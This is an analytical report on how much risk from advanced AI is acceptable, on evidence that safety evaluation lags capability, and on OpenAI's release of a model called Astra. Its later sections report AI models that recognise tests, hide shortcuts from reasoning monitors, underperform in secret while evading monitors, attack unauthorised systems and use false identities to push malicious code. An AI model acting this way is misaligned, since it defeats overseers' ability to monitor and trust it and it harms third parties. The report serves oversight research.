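Refusing a technology can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of combinations of assumptions, the earlier start nearly always saved more lives. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths over several decades. The early cars in the scenarios prevented some deaths immediately, and experience on the road helped engineers improve them.

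Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk within Reason* that society often gives too much weight to harm from action compared with harm from inaction, and to the hard-to-estimate risks of frontier technologies.

Kalra and Groves considered cars that were safer than human drivers from the first day, so they did not ask anyone to accept more danger than before. They argue against setting T far below a risk that people already bear. Their argument does not justify a new danger, such as help with biological weapons, unless the same AI prevents greater harm elsewhere. It also requires someone to know that the cars are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock found that showing this from deaths alone would take billions of miles of driving, so regulators would have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and simulations to tell a slightly safer car from a slightly more dangerous one.

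Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the cost of waiting to AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die of something. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

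(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits assume that the choice is between launching now and never launching. When safety research can reduce the danger, it may be better to wait, although some people will die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the danger. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the chance of disaster falls to

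(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

With his values of 2.5% for *m*₀ and 0.07% for *m*₁, this gives:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The acceptable risk depends on how fast research is making AI safer. Launching at a 20% risk is foolish if another year of research will halve that risk. But if another year will barely reduce it, someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive should launch even at a much higher risk.

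The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies far too many deaths in the first few years. With 0.76% in the formula and risk falling by 10% a year, the launch threshold drops from 19% to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% lengthens from eight months to about 11 years.

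Bostrom also tries more elaborate versions. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they give less weight to the extra centuries. If researchers make faster progress once they have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to finish it quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

He also adds safety tests that a system can pass or fail. In one scenario, these lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by about two years and slightly raise the risk. The tests still help on balance, because people can launch sooner after good results and hold back after bad ones. Their value depends on decision-makers acting on bad results.

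The argument applies to an AI that could cure ageing. It is a weak justification for rushing an ordinary release, because the only lives lost to a month's delay are those the model would have saved in that month. A better coding assistant may save close to none.

### Who takes the risk and who sets the limit

A patient can refuse surgery, but people who never use an AI model cannot opt out of the danger that it helps someone make a pathogen. One reader raised this objection in a comment on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that the paper's surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes and has a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds, and that his analysis would be useful whoever ought to decide about AI.

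Another possible reply is that governments routinely expose people to risks without asking each of them. Aeroplanes, for example, fly over the houses of people who never fly. But legislators permit this under public rules, and victims can claim compensation. The comparison therefore supports making a public decision about the risks of AI, but gives little support to a company that decides alone. And if Starr was roughly right that people accept a thousand times more risk when they choose it, a developer cannot infer from its customers' enthusiasm how much risk everyone else will tolerate.

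People's interests also differ. On Bostrom's reasoning, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour speed. This counts against treating caution as the obviously decent choice, because waiting is easiest for people who are healthy and comfortable. More troublingly, Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish decision-makers who care about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so safer methods may encourage them to launch sooner.

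Few people care only about their own life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from an early cure for ageing than most people. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but notes that the young also care about their parents.

His calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality and might well have wiped humanity out. Bostrom had already told the first commenter that concern for living people might be only one part of a more complicated moral view, and that he would not endorse it as the whole. A third commenter defended the focus on living people as close to what most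 people care about.

Giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones does this, the one-off risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. The second result assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover.

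Another doubt is whether people who depend on a technology still have a real choice about accepting its risks. Starr noted that driving began as a sport and had become a necessity by the 1960s. Something similar could happen with AI, and a simple extension of Jones's model shows when it would matter. With γ = 2, someone should accept a one-off risk of death of up to 7.7% to double their consumption. They should then accept the same risk to keep the extra consumption if giving up AI would only return them to where they started. But if the old ways of working have disappeared, and giving up AI would leave them with half their original consumption, they should accept a risk of up to 23%.

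The benefit of AI is the same in both cases, but the person tolerates three times the risk because they have lost the means to live without AI. Dependence can leave people much better off, as it has with electricity. But when people tolerate a high risk because they can no longer do without AI, that is poor evidence that they would have agreed to the risk at the start. A hospital that keeps staff who can work without AI, or an older model that it trusts, can judge the next version on its merits.

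Those who profit from releasing an AI system may also decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that no democratic process has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that technology companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits instead. Their main concern is military AI. They think talk of an arms race with China, and of speculative threats to human survival, has led people to accept systems that would fail established safety standards.

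They draw on Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and the public, through its representatives, decides how much to bear. In this report's terms, experts would estimate U and elected governments would choose T. A developer that applies its own safety framework to its own model both estimates U and chooses T. Starr had an interest in the question because he promoted nuclear power, and his method inferred consent from the risks people already tolerated.

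Developers could reply that someone has to set a limit before legislators do, and that outsiders know too little about the newest models to set it well. A company can also set itself a stricter limit than the law requires. This is a reasonable defence of letting companies set their own limits temporarily. It is weaker when a company raises its limit, because the company gains directly from the change while other people bear most of the added risk.

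Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI in safety-critical and military uses. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a system that makes fewer mistakes may still make ones that nobody is prepared for. That is a good reason for caution about a weapons system, or about a single model that thousands of hospitals use. It is less persuasive for self-driving cars, because a regulator can compare deaths from automated and human driving, and a passenger's alternative is usually a human driver.

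## Evidence on whether measurement is falling behind

Nobody publishes a yearly figure for U, the highest risk that the evidence can't rule out, so researchers can't plot it against the models' abilities. They have to judge from partial evidence about how fast abilities are growing, whether tests can still detect the growth, how much time testers get, and what outside experts think of the resulting safety arguments. Most of this evidence suggests that measurement is falling behind. The clearest exception is that some safeguards against misuse are getting stronger.

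### A test that ran out of hard tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from the evaluation group METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind gives the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* hours as

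1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The measure therefore provides little information about rare failures.

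To locate *h*, METR needs both tasks that the agent solves and tasks that it fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR (2026) noted in a March analysis of its own methods that none of the tasks took more than 30 hours.

By then the task set was already too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The top of the interval relies on extrapolation, because it is more than twice the length of the longest task. If horizons double every four months, progress from 5.3 to 66 hours would take more than 14 months, and METR could not tell where in that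 range the model stood. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths were doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

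Adding longer tasks restores the measurement for a while, but they are expensive to build. Having two experts each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost $960,000 at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. If the hardest of the new tasks were four times as long as the best model's current horizon, the best horizon would reach that length in about seven months at the current pace.

The trend has held up well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. In METR's own analysis,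 fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

Doublings also do not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore move from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

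Forecasters can use a reliable capability trend even if the levels of individual models are uncertain. But a developer that wants to show a model is below a danger threshold needs to know that model's level, which is what METR measures least well.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so it has no set of tasks that models can exhaust. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity, a common form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models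 typically give to the correct next piece of text is now rising by about 17% a year, up from 2%.

Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, suggests a more mundane one. OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements in quick succession, beginning with a model trained around March 2026. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should stay fast if AI is speeding up the research. Only a few models date from after the break, and all of them come from one company, so the data can't yet distinguish between the two explanations.

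Pretraining loss also doesn't capture anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). An evaluator who tracked only loss would have missed this improvement, which was one of the largest in recent years.

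Other measures also point to faster progress. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of its four metrics around the time that reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed none. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR investigation, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

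In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be for this to happen. Computing power also contributes to progress, so if its growth has not changed, researchers must be finding better methods two to three times as fast. They need experiments as well as labour, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, the output of new methods grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas are found first, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. Outside testers may not speed up nearly as much, since they usually can't use a company's internal models for their own work.

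None of these measures shows how dangerous a model is. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a computer can score, and OpenAI measured loss on its own code. Neither tests whether a model can help make a pathogen, whether it would act against its developer, or whether its safeguards would hold. Even in software, a horizon is an average. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task of the same length could fall into any of the three groups.

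### Scores that do not carry over to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities.

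Tests often overstate how well models do ordinary work. METR reports in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks in a popular programming test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave their models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's, differences too large to attribute to noise. However, the comparison tests the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and the tasks staff choose to hand over are not a random sample of their work.

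Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had given six models tasks from its own research, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. The two best models available, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, a substantial difference that the index did not show.

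For one task in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, work that bears directly on safety assurance. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Narayanan's view that evaluation will continue to need human judgement.

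Models' poor performance at real work offers little reassurance about the harm they could do in cyberattacks. Attackers don't need models to be very reliable, and hacking resembles the tasks models do best because an attacker can quickly check whether an attempt has succeeded. The gap between test scores and real-world results may therefore be much smaller for cyberattacks than for office work.

Cybersecurity is also where existing tests have lost their usefulness fastest. Astra got a perfect score on a public test, and Axios reported in July 2026 that many frontier models scored so highly on routine hacking tests that neither developers nor outside testers could properly measure their skill. Cisco built its own test because it had no better way to assess its new security models. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, called the situation "a crisis in benchmarking" and added that if every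 model scores 95%, the developers may have trained them on the test.

A saturated test still provides a lower bound on a model's capability, and a score of 95% is a clear warning. But the test no longer provides an upper bound, so evaluators cannot distinguish a model that barely passes from one that could do far worse damage, which is the difference between OpenAI's "high" and "critical" ratings.

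### How often models recognise a test

Better tasks would not help if models behaved differently whenever they noticed a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate the probability that each was a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

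That study asked models directly, so it measured whether they could recognise a test, not whether they would think of it unprompted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, examined how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

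METR returned to the question in November 2026, when Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task resembled a trap. A model that can identify alignment tests could do its best at programming problems and still behave unusually well whenever someone checks its honesty. High capability scores would then be no evidence that its alignment results were genuine.

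Evaluators can look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

The method works only while the written reasoning remains informative. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google presented the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while it reasons. Other developers could make the same mistake without noticing, because the model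 would appear better behaved.

A small amount of training can also give models more control over how they write their reasoning. In an experiment that METR reported in April 2026, researchers trained four reasoning models on a few examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the share of such instructions the models followed rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The low starting figure is reassuring, since a model with little control over its reasoning can't easily hide a plan there, but a little training was enough to triple that figure.

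### Less time than the tests take

In July 2026, testers told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test models. The *Financial Times* had reported a similar problem in April 2025. Its article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, whereas testers had spent six months on GPT-4. Both articles rely on a small number of people, many anonymous. Both report much shorter testing periods than in 2023, but they do not establish that the periods shortened further between 2025 and 2026.

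A few days is not enough even for METR's standard measurement. METR needs about 1,000 runs for each model, which in theory takes a day. In practice, equipment fails, some tasks need repair, and people have to check for runs in which the model cheated, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR also can't keep up with every release. Its list of results, last updated in May 2026, had no figures for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

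Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models now cheat more often and also recognise tests more often. More cheating means more work for human reviewers, who must decide in each suspicious run whether the model solved the task or found a way around it. A tester with a fixed number of days must then either examine fewer runs or accept more doubtful ones.

Developers can test a model throughout its development, with unlimited access and far more computing power than outside groups have. OpenAI had weeks to follow up its warning that it could not rule out a critical ability in Astra. Shorter outside testing therefore leaves everyone else more dependent on what the developer chooses to report, but it does not prove that the developer knows less about the model.

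### What outside reviewers found in the safety arguments

METR tested that dependence in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

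In the formula U = *c* × *s*, *c* is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and *s* is the chance of harm despite safeguards. METR accepted the low estimate because it considered *c* low. That reason weakens as models become more capable. If Anthropic's next models can do what the July models could not, the company will need better evidence about *s*, the part METR found least convincing.

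Google DeepMind also relied on the model's limited ability when it argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. It first claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. DeepMind therefore only had to rule out one ability, but the tests prove much less if a model can cause severe harm without having both.

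Six reviewers spent about four person-months on this safety case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They looked for ways to cause severe harm without great stealth, and found two accidents in which one bad change passed through the ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

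The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were honest mistakes, and that a hostile model would have to hide its intentions while making a similar change. That would take some stealth, though perhaps much less than a highly skilled person has. The CrowdStrike example is enough to show that DeepMind needed evidence for its first step. The reviewers found that DeepMind had offered only a short analogy with the supervision of human employees.

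DeepMind's safety case also did not define "severe harm" or explain whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Android, Gmail and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the argument when it decided to release the model. They also wanted the safety case to state what would make it expire, because it assumes the model lacks some abilities that developers deliberately build. For example, developers want an assistant to understand its own situation because that makes it more useful.

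Some of the complaints concern format, because the reviewers judged the safety case by a method that DeepMind may not have tried to follow. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests. Other developers' arguments may have worse faults that nobody outside can find. The review appeared at the end of April 2026, after METR had published results for a successor model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was too late to inform the release it examined, though the review could still improve the next safety case.

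Outsiders who get closer access cannot always share what they learn. METR saw a great deal of confidential information when it investigated AI-assisted research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did this to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but other experts still cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

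### Where assurance has gained ground

Safeguards against misuse provide the strongest evidence for the optimists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, searches for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to defeat the later model's.

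Such an increase should stop many casual attackers, who have neither the skill nor the patience for a full day's work. It does much less against a determined group, and the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and progress has been uneven between companies. Still, it shows that *s* can fall quickly when a developer tries to lower it, even as abilities grow.

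Outside testers have also learned to ask developers better questions. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. Such answers help evaluators interpret a model's failed attempt, because poor elicitation or hidden features of training can spoil a test without the tester knowing. But the approach depends on the company's honesty, and METR expected it to need considerable work as models became more capable.

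Monitoring has had some success as well. In August 2025, METR's Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa repeated a Google DeepMind experiment and found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade a monitor that read their reasoning. In a later METR study, harder hidden tasks were easier to detect, which is encouraging because a serious attack is likely to be hard to carry out. But the same study found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, so developers cannot assume that today's results will last.

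Outside review has grown from almost nothing. In late 2025, METR aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry (*Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025). A year later, it had criticised one leading developer's risk report and investigated the same company from the inside. The criticisms are partly a sign of progress, because in 2023 developers did not publish arguments detailed enough to criticise.

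### Results that would show the gap closing

These gains and losses are measured in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. For example, a 40-fold rise in the time needed to defeat one safeguard does not cancel a threefold rise in the length of tasks a model can do. But each measure could change in ways that pessimists would find hard to explain.

For measurement to keep pace, METR's tasks would have to stay ahead of the models. When METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, its task set was reliable up to 16 hours, or 1.3 times the model's horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that ratio would fall to 0.4. Evaluators would be gaining on capabilities if new tasks kept the ratio above, say, four through several model releases and the confidence intervals narrowed. They would also need equally hard tests in biology and cybersecurity, where a missed ability could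 do the most harm.

For measurement to keep up with evaluation awareness, new models' AUC for telling tests from real use would have to fall towards 0.5, which is chance. This may be too much to expect from systems that are getting better at almost everything. A more realistic sign would be that models behave equally well when researchers change whether the models believe they are being tested. In their written reasoning, models would also have to mention a larger share of the shortcuts they take, without taking more shortcuts overall.

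Outside testers would need access to each model for longer than their tests take. If METR's standard evaluation takes two weeks, METR would need at least two weeks of full access before release, and the developer would then need time to act on the results. For every model, developers could publish how many days testers had and what limits were placed on their access, so that the record no longer depends on occasional interviews.

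The time needed to defeat safeguards would have to rise from hours to weeks or months, at every major developer and for every serious kind of misuse. Testers should be free to use the best available AI, because attackers will use it too. A result that holds only against people working without AI could be outdated by the next model release.

At present, METR agrees that the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do enough damage. The most convincing change would be for outside reviewers with full access to find the risk low even when they assume a model has the dangerous ability, because they tested its safeguards and could not defeat them. Assurance would then no longer depend on the models' limited capabilities.

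## What developers did when they could not rule out danger

Once a developer cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, it can no longer rely on the model's limited abilities to show that it is safe. OpenAI reached that point with Astra in August 2026. It slowed its work on the model and released it four weeks later, with important questions still open. At the end of September it cancelled the release of the next version because tests had shown it misbehaving. Weak safety results can therefore stop a launch, but the open questions about Astra did not.

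### Four weeks in August

In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. The sequence of events below comes from OpenAI's later statements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls |
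| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that fell short of its new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold and that many Astra workloads were still paused |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient |
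| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the break-in. After the warning about Astra, OpenAI let training and testing of the model continue in isolated systems under constant monitoring, while its other work on the model had to wait. It moved safety research into those systems first. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

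The resulting delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date, and some of the 27 days between the warning and the launch probably went on tests it would have run anyway. OpenAI also briefly staggered the launch. Selected organisations in its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, got Astra first, and paying subscribers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The lasting restriction was on Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

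### A halt without a standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls required at that level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 text did not specify them. OpenAI therefore still had to work out the standard when Astra needed to meet it.

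Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on when the rule took effect. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra, but on 7 August it had not confirmed that the model was critical, and by the time it did, new safeguards were in place. If the rule applies only after confirmation, however, it gives no protection while evaluators suspect a dangerous ability that they can't rule out. OpenAI's partial pause did cover the weeks before confirmation, which was more than the rule required on that reading.

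OpenAI itself made the decision to release. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

### The evidence that OpenAI published

Once tests had confirmed the ability, OpenAI's case for release depended on *s*, the chance of serious harm despite the safeguards. OpenAI had to consider both that attackers might use Astra and that Astra might attack something on its own initiative.

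Access limits are an important part of the defence against attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety document for the launch, reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that an attacker could use a flaw) with ordinary access, and 92% with the special access given to vetted security workers. The defence therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets those users and on nobody stealing their accounts.

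OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks, and one part of its automated search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. The attacking programs had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see. They found new ways to get help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private firms then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI accepts that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

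For the second route, OpenAI based a test on the July break-in. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted decoy systems nearby that they had no permission to attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's as serious overreach, such as using a password without permission to read private messages.

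Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor found no response that belonged to a broader hostile plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks. This upper limit assumes that the monitor would have recognised every case.

OpenAI's own results cast doubt on this. When it instructed Astra to underperform secretly on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all cases for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if Astra ever tried it. OpenAI was still confident enough to release Astra because it had misbehaved less often than its predecessor in tests. But a model that hides its intentions better will also tend to look better behaved, so the poor monitoring result weakens the evidence from those tests. Six days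 after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### What outside testers found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, set Astra 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts got stronger results. They gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and left it to work without advice. After 29 hours it had broken out of a widely used browser's protections, in a version without some of the usual defences. Twelve hours later it had done the same to the official release. Anyone who saw only Irregular's results might have put Astra below the Critical level.

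The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. In some cases it invented false identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside projects in two of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, so the institute could not tell whether it would attack real targets. The institute found no sabotage when Astra assisted with simulated AI safety research.

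The institute also found that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor. A monitor has much less to read when a model can do this. But the institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks, where their performance matters most.

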